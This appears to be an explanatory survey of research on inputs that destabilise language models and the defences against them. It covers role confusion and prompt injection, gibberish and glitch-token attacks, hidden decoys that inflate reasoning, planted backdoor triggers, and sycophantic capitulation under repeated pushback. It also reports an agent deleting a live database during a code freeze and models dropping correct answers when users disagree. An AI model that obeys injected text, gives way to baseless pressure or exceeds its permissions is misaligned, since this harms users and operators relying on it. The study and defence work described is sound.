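# Inputs that break an AI system's narrative consistency, and the filters against them

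## What narrative consistency is in a language model, and how it can be attacked

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers use these models to build chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are assistants that can take actions such as running commands, opening web pages and sending email. Both behave reliably only while the text they produce stays consistent, which means that it keeps the same speaker, facts and task, and attributes words to whoever wrote them.

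"Narrative consistency" is a convenient name for this, not an established technical term. The evidence on it is spread across separate literatures on persona drift (a model's behaviour moving away from its trained assistant character), models that drop a correct answer when a user pushes back, goal drift (an agent gradually departing from its assigned objective), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model should only read as data) and poisoning of an assistant's stored memory. A destabilising input is text that somebody writes to break the consistency or replace it with their own story.

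### One stream of text

A model works in small pieces of text called tokens. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one,

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it, and the process repeats. The sequence $x_1, \dots, x_t$ is the context: the developer's instructions, the conversation, any documents or web pages, any stored notes. Apart from the context the model has only its weights, the fixed numbers that training left behind. There is no third place with a protected record of who the assistant is or what it has promised, and nothing in the formula marks who wrote which token.

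Chat software adds role tags, special markers that show where each speaker's text begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five roles: the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant's visible reply, the assistant's private reasoning, and tool output such as a fetched web page. System instructions outrank user messages, and the assistant should use tool output as information but never treat it as instructions.

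But the tags are tokens too. The model learns in training to treat text differently depending on the tag before it, and this habit can fail. When it does, the model treats text from one source as if it came from a more trusted one, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of language model applications to the same design, in which data and instructions share a channel. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

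### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant as a character in the text that a language model continues, a view that researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, have found useful. During pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of human writing, and to do that well it has to model the people in it, real and fictional. Developers then give the model a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's lines. Further training, called post-training, adjusts those lines until they are helpful and harmless. The paper claims that post-training selects and refines one character from the many learned in pre-training, and that this character's traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

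One piece of evidence is that a model's behavior depends heavily on the format of its input. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markup, it continued the request as if it were a line in a programming notebook's metadata instead of writing a poem. Another is that training a model to write insecure code can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations. This is much easier to explain if each training example is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is than if training merely teaches skills. Researchers have also found the Assistant Axis, a direction in models' activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text) that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports the narrower claim that post-training did not create the models' internal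 representations of emotional content, since classifiers could read that content from the activations of purely pre-trained models as well as from those of their post-trained versions.

The character a model plays also affects which text it claims to have written. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 characters, then asked the model, either as itself or in one of those voices, whether it had written a given summary. As the plain Assistant, it claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, the librarian's with 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. When playing the pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries at a rate of 0.97, but when playing the dragon, it claimed the pirate's at only 0.30. For voices far from the Assistant, the best predictor G. found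 of whether the model would claim a text was how much less surprising the text was to the model in that voice than as the Assistant, as though the Assistant were always the other possible author. The study is correlational, covers one model and didn't involve attempts to deceive it. Still, the model's answers about authorship changed with the character it was playing, which suggests that an attack on identity can also damage attribution.

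Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's agency belongs to the Assistant character. By agency they mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and acting to realise them. On the "shoggoth" view, the model itself is an agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and only the simulated character has goals. On the "router" view, which lies between these two, post-training may have built a simple mechanism that chooses which character answers. For example, a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play someone who lies, or it could switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the user is misled even though no character lies. On the "narrative" view, the model continues a whole story, which may take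 a turn for the worse that the Assistant character never planned.

The evidence does not settle which view is right. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip was about to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model wrote the favourable result 88% of the time and the unfavourable one 1% of the time, while the pre-trained model typically stayed near even odds across many variants. Some of the Assistant's traits therefore affect what the model writes in the user's voice. This counts against the purest engine view and is compatible with most of the others. The question matters for monitoring because a monitor that tracks only the Assistant's traits could miss problems that come from the router or the plot.

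### Four things that have to stay fixed

Narrative consistency means that a system keeps the same identity, claims, goals and record of who said what throughout an interaction. An invented conversation shows these failing one at a time.

A museum runs an assistant for its ticket desk, with instructions to sell tickets, answer questions about visits and leave refunds to the staff. A visitor asks about Mondays, and the assistant correctly replies that the museum is closed. When she chats about her last trip, it says it remembers her from the entrance, where it was on duty that morning. It has lost its identity as a program, which can't work a shift at the door. She then says she is sure she came on a Monday, and the assistant agrees that the museum opens on Mondays, dropping its earlier claim without new evidence. She is annoyed about the price, and the assistant spends the next few replies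 working out how she could get her money back, so it is now pursuing her goal instead of the museum's. Finally, she pastes in an email in which a friend writes that the ticket desk has already approved a refund. The assistant confirms that, as it said earlier, it has approved the refund, mistaking the friend's claim for something it said itself.

Every one of those replies could be polite and grammatical, but a change between them breaks consistency if the assistant has no reason for it or doesn't acknowledge it. If the visitor had produced a notice of new Monday opening hours, the assistant would have been right to revise its answer, as long as it said it was doing so.

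*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), by Stefano Natangelo, an oncologist at the University of Milan, is the closest thing in the literature to a test of narrative consistency as a whole. It proposes five axes: situated memory (important facts come back when they matter, as when a food allergy mentioned in the first session shapes the meal plan in the fifth), goal persistence, autonomous self-correction, stability of style and stated positions, and continuity of persona or role. Natangelo argues that continuity requires all five together, and that a system strong on one axis and weak on the others shows only "fragmented competence". He also argues that larger models and longer contexts will not produce continuity, because current systems rebuild everything from the supplied text at each step.

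Despite its name, Natangelo's framework is not yet a test that can be run. He offers no protocol, scores, pass mark or new data, and describes his four case studies as illustrative. In one of them, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze. An engineer might explain that incident just as well by the agent's permissions as by a missing identity, and the framework provides no way to decide between the two. His five axes also cover the first three parts of the definition better than the fourth. None of them covers attribution failures, such as a model mistaking a web page for its user. The framework is useful mainly as a list of what a measurement would have to include, above all multiple sessions and pressure on the system to drift.

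### Nonsense, and sense of the wrong kind

A successful destabilising input can have two different effects. One is incoherence, where the output stops making sense. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a request for endless repetition made an assistant's output decay into text resembling its pre-training data. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received only an unfilled template placeholder and replied with many lines of a Python script. The model was still predicting text, but no longer as the assistant character.

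The other outcome is substitution, where the output stays coherent but follows the attacker's story, as with the museum assistant's refund. Substitution is much harder to detect because checks for garbled grammar, repetition or statistically odd wording find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know which words came from the email and compare the reply with the museum's instructions and what the assistant had really said before. The reply alone looks like good customer service, and even a reviewer who reads the whole context may be taken in if they read it carelessly, because it contains the false premise.

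Strange input does not reliably produce strange output. Researchers have used optimisation to find strings of near-gibberish that get a model to comply fluently with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suspect that such strings exploit bugs in the underlying model and so corrupt its portrayal of the character, roughly as getting an author drunk might change how a character in the story behaves. A filter that detects nonsense would have to check the input to catch these attacks, because the output looks normal.

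Substitution often works by exploiting the model's consistency. The model is good at continuing the text in front of it plausibly, and that text includes whatever the attacker has just added. Natangelo holds that in current models, immediate cues override earlier commitments. Marks and colleagues note that many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse) rest on a similar principle, that once a reply has begun helpfully, the most consistent way to continue is to keep helping. A model can therefore depart from its instructions because it is staying consistent with the last three turns. Telling it to "be consistent" does not help much unless the instruction also specifies what it should be consistent with.

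Models also contradict themselves without being attacked. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and reversed itself in the same response. Showing that an input destabilises a model therefore requires knowing how often the model contradicts itself without that input.

### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

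A threat model describes what an attacker can do, and a claim that a defence works means little without one. NIST sorts attackers by their capabilities. An attacker with query access is a user who types messages. An attacker with resource control never talks to the assistant but can alter a document or web page that it will later read, which is the usual route for prompt injection. NIST also lists control over the training data and over the model's weights, but these change the model itself rather than the story it is reading.

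According to Natangelo, the memory features of deployed assistants mostly save notes outside the model and put them back into the prompt later. An attacker who gets a false note saved can therefore influence conversations long after the original message. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the security non-profit OWASP lists "memory and context poisoning" among the risks for AI agents, along with the hijacking of an agent's goals.

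Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows all of it, including the weights, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. Whether the attacker adapts matters more for defences. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly, so a filter that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against new ones.

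NIST names four aims an attacker may have: to make the system unavailable, to make it misperform in the attacker's favour, to extract private information, and to get around restrictions on misuse. Incoherence mostly serves the first aim. The other three usually require a system that still works, so they call for substitution.

### Where a filter can sit, and how to score it

A filter, in the broad sense, is any check that blocks, flags or alters something on its way through the system. There are four places to put one:

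- **Input:** the filter reads messages, documents and web pages before the model does. It can stop an attack early, but it has to guess from the text alone what the model would do with it.
- **Output:** the filter reads the reply, or the action an agent is about to take. It sees the actual result, and for the reasons above it may find nothing odd about it.
- **Memory:** the filter checks notes before the system saves them, or before it returns them to the context.
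- **Internal state:** the filter reads the model's activations, or changes them. Anthropic, for instance, builds activation probes, classifiers that look for traits such as deception inside the network, for its audits of models before release.

Natangelo objects that safety filters are reactive because they act after the model has generated its text. This is true only of output filters. He also argues that blocking a sentence does not give the model a lasting commitment, which applies to all filters that only block.

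The attack success rate is one of two numbers that describe how a filter performs. It is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker succeeds, and which of the two a study reports matters a good deal. Suppose testers try ten attacks on each of 100 forbidden requests, and for 40 of the requests exactly one attempt gets through. The rate is 4% of attempts and 40% of cases. The base can change even within one paper. Ye and colleagues report results on 313 harmful chat requests, 100 attacks against an agent with access to a file of secrets, and 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data.

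The success rate also depends on the attack used. In the test with the secrets file, ordinary prompt injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Most of the models would have looked safe if tested only with these injections, but a stronger attack that Ye and colleagues devised succeeded 56 to 70% of the time on every model.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that a filter wrongly flags. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so neither rate means much alone. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives 100,000 legitimate messages and 10 attacks in a day, and its filter catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate messages. The filter raises 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real.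 Nobody knows the true proportion of attacks in ordinary traffic, but recorded incidents are few. Even so, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's ranking for the third year running.

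## Inputs that push reasoning into nonsense or endless loops

Some attackers only want the model to give a wrong answer, or to keep generating text at someone else's expense, rather than to follow a particular story. Their inputs range from unreadable strings to an ordinary remark about cats, and the readable ones have turned out to be the harder problem.

### Gibberish, rare tokens and repetition

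In a gibberish attack, the attacker picks an output, and a program searches for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to produce it. The program uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would help, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, ran such searches mainly against LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta. A string of 256 optimised tokens made the model answer every time with a particular list of random numbers, which it would normally never do, and the 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Another string made the model write replies that never stopped.

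The strings are less random than they look. Many contain fragments of programming commands or switch between languages, which pulls the model out of its conversational style. Others leave a bracket open. The model closes it in its reply and continues as if the prompt's author were still writing, which is a form of role confusion.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reported that strings optimised on one reading-comprehension model also worked, to some degree, on models with different architectures. Strings can also transfer to closed chat models, but this takes much more computation. Gibberish is the easiest kind of attack to filter, because a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, catches most of it.

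Rare tokens are a related weakness. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, often using a different collection of text, so the vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appear in the training data. The model learns almost nothing about what these "glitch tokens" mean, so its response to one may have little to do with the request. Geiping and colleagues' optimiser found some of these tokens by itself and used them against LLaMA-2. Developers should be able to list a vocabulary's rarely trained tokens and block them, so this weakness looks easier to fix than the others.

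Repetition can derail a model without any strange tokens. In the case that Marks and colleagues describe, a request for endless repetition ended in text resembling pre-training data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) discusses how a model's confidence in continuing a repetition grows as it repeats. That partly explains the behavior, since it accounts for why the output keeps going but not why it eventually changes into something else. Perhaps a thousand copies of one word resemble no conversation from post-training, so little keeps the output in the Assistant character once a different token appears, though this is a guess.

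### Irrelevant sentences added to a sound question

In an experiment from *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), adding phrases with no content to questions cut a model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. The phrases contained words such as "next" and "last", which the model used as cues for choosing an operation. Equally empty phrases made of words it mostly ignored lowered accuracy only to 27.1%, so most of the damage came from the false cues rather than the extra text.

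An irrelevant sentence can lead a reasoning model to a wrong answer, even though the model writes out a long chain of working first. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested this with an automated method called CatAttack. One model added material to maths problems, a second (DeepSeek V3) tried to solve them, and a third checked the answers. V3 could solve 1,618 of the original 2,000 problems, and CatAttack found an altered version that V3 failed for 574 of those, or 35%. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also failed 114 of these 574 altered problems. But when the researchers checked by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, and about 80% of those showed a real error by the model, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine.

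They then attached three fixed additions to 225 problems: a general remark about saving money, a piece of trivia about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8%, which is 2.83 times its usual rate.

The paper's headline result is that errors more than tripled. For R1, that was an increase from three or four wrong answers to about ten on 225 problems. The combined figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions caused an error, so each problem had three chances to go wrong. Individually, the additions multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The one that made no difference appears to have been the cat trivia, which according to the abstract more than doubles the odds of a wrong answer.

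The effect on length is easier to believe. With an addition attached to the question, 28% of R1's replies were more than 1.5 times their original length, as were 26.4% of OpenAI o1's and 42% of the smaller model's. Some of this variation would occur between any two runs of the same question, but 15% of the smaller model's replies more than quadrupled in length.

### Making a model think far longer than it needs to

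A reasoning model decides as it goes how long to work on a problem. The operator's cost for one request is roughly

$$C \approx \kappa\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{rp}} + L_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the input, the reasoning and the answer. An attacker who can make the reasoning term large with a small input can run up the bill or slow the service for everyone else. Users on a flat subscription don't pay for the extra tokens and often can't see them.

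In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) used prompt injection to make models reason for longer. They hid a decoy problem in a document that the model would retrieve to answer somebody else's question. The model worked through the decoy in its private reasoning and then usually answered the real question as well as before. The number of reasoning tokens rose in nearly every combination of nine models and three question sets, by up to 46 times.

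That maximum comes from o1 on SQuAD, a set of simple reading questions, where the decoy increased reasoning from about 160 tokens to 7,440. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, reasoning rose from 570 tokens to 7,150, a 13-fold increase. The decoy added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, and the multiplier was larger on SQuAD mostly because its questions needed less reasoning to begin with. Accuracy held up on the factual questions but less reliably on longer puzzles. Claude 3.7's score on murder mysteries, for example, fell from 80% to 66%.

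A decoy's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it. The models used an average of 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on a Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suspect that when a problem has many small steps that the model can check, it keeps checking and backtracking. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) supports this with its finding that text that seemed to call for more reasoning reliably slowed a robot down, while arbitrary text in its view did not.

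Decoys optimised on one model also work on others. Those optimised on o1 multiplied R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than those optimised on R1 itself (10.5), though decoys from the smaller o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9. In coding agents, the largest increases ranged from 2.8 times for Claude Code to 12.7 times for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and the code still passed every test. Newer models were no better protected. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, though some of the difference may be because newer models reason at greater length in general.

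An attacker can also prompt the model directly. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. Across ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the best version drew an average of 18,759 tokens per reply, with averages for individual models ranging from 2,689 for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. A version with shorter puzzles, averaging 60 input tokens, drew about 17,000 tokens per reply.

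For comparison, the paper reports that problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, drew about 11,900 tokens from the same models. The attack therefore uses only about one and a half times as many tokens as a legitimate hard question, and it looks like one. When Liu and colleagues combined a check on the prompt with a check on the first 2,000 tokens of the reply, they caught 1.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the AIME problems, which is hardly better than flagging at random. However, the puzzles seem to work only when they are the question itself. When Kumar and colleagues tried this attack in their own document-based setting, o1's reasoning grew only from about 920 tokens to 1,100.

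### Reasoning that never finishes

Reasoning models can get stuck in loops even when no one is attacking them. Pipis and colleagues counted a reply as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive pieces of text) appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, the small OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies to AIME math problems, while the larger model that had supplied its training examples looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its replies to the hardest problems and 13% of its replies to the easiest.

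Their explanation starts with a model that can't tell which of $n$ possible next steps is the right one. Suppose its training examples take the right step with probability $1-p$ and an easy, circular step, such as restating a known fact, with probability $p$. The best the model can do is to give

$$P(\text{circular step}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each candidate step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the examples make progress 70% of the time, but that probability is split among five candidates, so each gets only 0.14 while the circular step gets 0.3. At temperature zero, the model therefore keeps restating the fact. In a second mechanism, the model moves forward but makes the same mistake whenever it returns to a similar point.

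Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 tasks that provoke loops, including long divisions, truth-teller puzzles and logical paradoxes. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62% of them. Commercial models looped less often, from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning turned on to 23.4% for MiMo-V2-Flash, and almost none of them ever looped on ordinary AIME problems. In loops made of sentences rather than digits, the models began repeating ideas before they repeated wording. Sentences opening with "But" or "Wait" became more frequent, the model's attention concentrated on them, and then its activations became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

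*Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier findings that when a question lacks a critical premise, reasoning models also tend to go in circles instead of declining to answer, and that agents may keep simulating their surroundings internally when they should be acting.

The most dramatic result comes from *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which drove four models to their maximum length in 100% of cases on three benchmarks. The researchers optimised an embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, so that a hesitation followed each finished step. No ordinary token has such an embedding, and the attack stopped working when they replaced it with the nearest real tokens. To trigger it from text, they had to plant the embedding in the model's weights. *BadThink* (2025) uses training to plant a trigger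 that makes reasoning on AIME problems about five times longer and is meant to leave the answers unchanged. Both results are good reasons to care where a downloaded model comes from, but they don't show that a typed message can deadlock an untampered one.

### Does recursive contradiction dissolve an identity?

A stronger claim is that repeatedly contradicting a model can break down the identity it has assumed. The direct evidence is a single informal trial by an independent researcher, who had ChatGPT play an agent in a simulated security test and then repeatedly sent it one word meaning that it had failed. ChatGPT dropped the role after the first message and returned to its usual behaviour. The researcher judged its replies to be increasingly disoriented as the messages continued.

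This doesn't establish much. The role ended after one message, before anything could have been recursive, and the model returned to its trained assistant character, arguably the more stable of the two identities. The repeated word was unexplained criticism rather than a contradiction, closer to the pushback that makes models abandon correct answers. Anyone's replies to the same bare word would eventually seem lost.

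A controlled version would compare real contradictions about the role with repeated criticism, a repeated neutral word and an ordinary conversation, all with the same number of turns. It would run each condition many times on several models, with and without an assigned role, and ask the model about its identity after every turn. Raters who don't know the condition would score the answers, counting leaving the role, adopting another identity and writing nonsense as separate outcomes. A plain question at the end would show whether the effect lasts.

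Testers could also measure the effect on the model's token probabilities. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proposes a robustness score based on how far small changes to an input shift those probabilities at each step. If contradiction has a distinct effect, it should shift them more than a neutral rewording of the same length does. The nearest controlled evidence so far comes from the paradoxes Duan and colleagues used, but those concern loops in reasoning and don't involve an assumed identity that the model could lose.

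### Budgets, loop detectors and trimmed context

The simplest remedy is a token budget, a hard limit on the length of a reply. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which 10% of requests were attacks and the rest were short factual questions:

| Limit on reply length (tokens) | Share of computing time used by attacks | Loss of legitimate requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
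| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Even the tightest limit leaves attackers with far more than their share. It would also cut off many answers to legitimate questions, since AIME problems took about 11,900 tokens on average. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the budget from the user's question alone, because an attacker who controls a retrieved document could otherwise use it to increase the budget. That seems sensible against decoys, but it doesn't help when the attacker is the user.

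Loop detection is cheaper for honest users because a reply that repeats itself word for word has rarely got anywhere. The count that Pipis and colleagues use would work as a detector, though only after the model has wasted the tokens. Duan and colleagues try to predict sentence loops earlier with CUSUM, a method that adds up small departures from normal. In its standard form it tracks

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

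where $x_t$ is the warning signal at step $t$, here a shift in the model's activations, and $k$ is the amount of variation to tolerate. An alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold. The difficulty is that a burst of "wait, but" may also come just before a model finds its mistake, so an early alarm risks stopping the reasoning that was about to succeed. Raising the temperature reduces looping as well, but Pipis and colleagues found that replies from weaker models stayed longer than necessary, and in Duan and colleagues' tests loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.

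None of this catches a decoy or a well-made puzzle, because the reasoning they provoke is coherent and keeps progressing. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) argues for monitoring the reasoning as it happens, which could at least reveal that a model asked about Mars is solving a different problem.

One defense against decoys in documents is to remove whatever doesn't bear on the question. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o do this on multi-step puzzles. When the decoy was woven into the document's subject, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but roughly halved accuracy, because it also removed useful facts. With a generic decoy, the extra reasoning remained and accuracy fell to zero. Having a model paraphrase the document cut the reasoning sharply in both cases, with accuracy at 40 to 50%, compared with 60% originally. These comparisons are rough, since the undefended model scored 100% under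 attack, which suggests a very small sample.

Trimming might work better for stray sentences in maths problems, but a model would still have to judge which sentences matter. CatAttack's pipeline checked whether its additions changed a problem's meaning, yet human reviewers later found that the meaning had changed in about 40% of the altered problems they reviewed.

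## Pressure that makes a model abandon its own answers

A user can make a model abandon a correct answer just by disagreeing with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, because the model favors agreement with the user over accuracy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), even a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of models' answers, and an explicit false claim from the user changed 15 to 34%. OpenAI's o3, the best of the reasoning models when users didn't push back, still gave way in 18% of trials.

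### Eight rounds of disagreement

Reasoning models might hold out better because they work out their answers and can recheck the working. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, using nine reasoning models from 2025 and 700 multiple-choice questions in 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, a script sent it eight follow-ups in random order, one per round, none containing any evidence. The supposed user asks whether the model is sure, tells it to think again, proposes a particular wrong answer, complains of feeling misled, insults it, claims to be an expert, says that most people disagree, and pretends to agree with it while naming a wrong answer.

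| Model | First answers correct | Average accuracy over the follow-ups | Conversations with no wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS | 88.7% | 98.5% | 95% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 93% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.4% | 96.5% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 87% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 60% |
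| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported |

Most of the reasoning models kept their answers under pressure more often than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. Claude 4.5 initially gave the most correct answers but kept the fewest, so accuracy and resistance to pressure are evidently different abilities.

The follow-up column covers only questions that the model first got right, so follow-up accuracy above initial accuracy can't show that models recover from errors, although Li and colleagues suggest it does. The GPT-4o baseline comes from the group's earlier paper, *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the questions and follow-ups as MT-Consistency. That paper reports 71.3%, apparently because it also counts the questions GPT-4o first got wrong; dividing 71.3% by GPT-4o's initial accuracy of 78.1%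 gives 91.3%.

### A score that punishes early failure

Average accuracy treats a mistake in the first round like a mistake in the eighth. *Firm or Fickle?* therefore proposes position-weighted consistency,

$$f^{\gamma}(\mathbf{s}) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} s_i\,\gamma^i, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model gives the correct answer in a round and 0 if it doesn't, and the count starts at zero. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and four rounds, the weights are 1, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. A model that fails only the first round scores 0.624, and a model that fails only the last scores 1.56, although both are right 75% of the time.

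The limit of one half makes every round outweigh all the rounds after it. Even if the conversation went on forever, the later weights would add up to

$$\gamma^{i+1} + \gamma^{i+2} + \dots = \gamma^i \cdot \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is less than $\gamma^i$ exactly when $\gamma$ is below one half. The score therefore ranks two conversations as a dictionary ranks two words, by the first place where they differ. This has an odd consequence. A model that is right in the first round and wrong in the next three scores 1, which beats the 0.624 of a model that stumbles once and then recovers for good. That may suit a user who leaves after one follow-up, but it fits badly with the paper's stated aim of rewarding quick recovery.

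It also flatters Claude 4.5, which was still right about 95% of the time in the first two rounds and dropped to 78% by the fourth. Its score of 1.675 isn't significantly different from GPT-4o's 1.693, while its average accuracy is significantly lower. (These scores imply a $\gamma$ of more than 0.4, at which even a perfect run can't exceed 1.67.)

### How the answers change, and after which message

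Li and colleagues sort the conversations into seven types. In the first, the model never gives a wrong answer. In the others, it recovers from a wrong answer at once, recovers after at least two wrong rounds, flips after the first round and never recovers, flips only in the last two rounds, flips twice and ends up wrong, or changes back and forth at least three times. About a fifth of the conversations (1,108 of 5,595) contained a flip. In just over half of those, the model was wrong for a few rounds and then returned to the correct answer, so a user who stopped reading early could still be left with a wrong one. Claude 4.5 changed back and forth in 94 conversations, more than any other model.

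The paper also names five failure modes: self-doubt (338 cases), social conformity (337), emotional susceptibility (278), reasoning fatigue (239) and suggestion hijacking (155), in which the model adopts a wrong answer that the user has proposed. It emphasizes that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures. This is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because every mode except reasoning fatigue is determined by the message that came before the flip. Those four modes add up to exactly 1,108, the number of conversations with a flip, and self-doubt and social conformity make up 61% of that total. Self-doubt covers two of the eight messages and social conformity covers three, so together they cover 62.5% of the messages and cause about the share of flips one would expect if every message worked equally well.

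The fifth, reasoning fatigue, is supposed to mean that reasoning gets worse under sustained pressure. Claude had 94 cases of fatigue and 94 conversations in which it changed its answer back and forth, and the paper takes this match as confirmation. But the two counts are identical for all nine models, which suggests that fatigue is just another name for changing answers back and forth.

Among the individual messages, proposing a specific wrong answer had the highest or second-highest flip rate on every model, while claiming to be an expert had the lowest on most. The effects of other messages varied by model. Claude 4.5 gave way most readily when told that most people disagreed, and the GPT models were more sensitive to hurt feelings and insults. *Not One Belief* (2026) supports the first result with an experiment that separates the user's disagreement from the answer the user names. For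 short factual questions, the named answer accounted for almost all of the effect. This may be because it gives the model something definite to switch to, whereas plain disagreement leaves the model to find its own replacement.

I would not lean hard on the exact ranking, though, and neither should a developer choosing which message to defend against.

The paper uses a single wording for each type of message, so "expert" pressure may have seemed weak only because of how that one message was worded. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five paraphrases of each type of pushback and found that an earlier result for one small model had depended on the wording. The order of the messages may matter too. Grok-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.3% in round five to 91.5% in round six and was back at 98.3% in round eight. Such jumps should average out if every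 question has its own random order, so many questions probably shared one. That would make it hard to separate the effect of a message from the effect of its position. The script also never responds to what the model says, so an attacker who adapts could well do better.

### Reminding the model how sure it was

*Firm or Fickle?* also proposes a defence, Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG). It computes a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer,

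$$\text{confidence} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m},$$

where $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the probabilities of the $m$ tokens, and writes the score into the conversation beside the answer. When the user objects, the model can read how sure it was. On GPT-4o this raised average accuracy from 71.3% to 74.8% of all questions and kept it nearly level over eight rounds.

The defence did not help GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues found that the model's confidence barely predicted whether it was right. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.57, and guessing would give 0.5. The scores clustered around 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Li and colleagues suspect that long chains of reasoning make the model confident whatever the quality of its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence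 Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes a related bias in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. These models became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, yet gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

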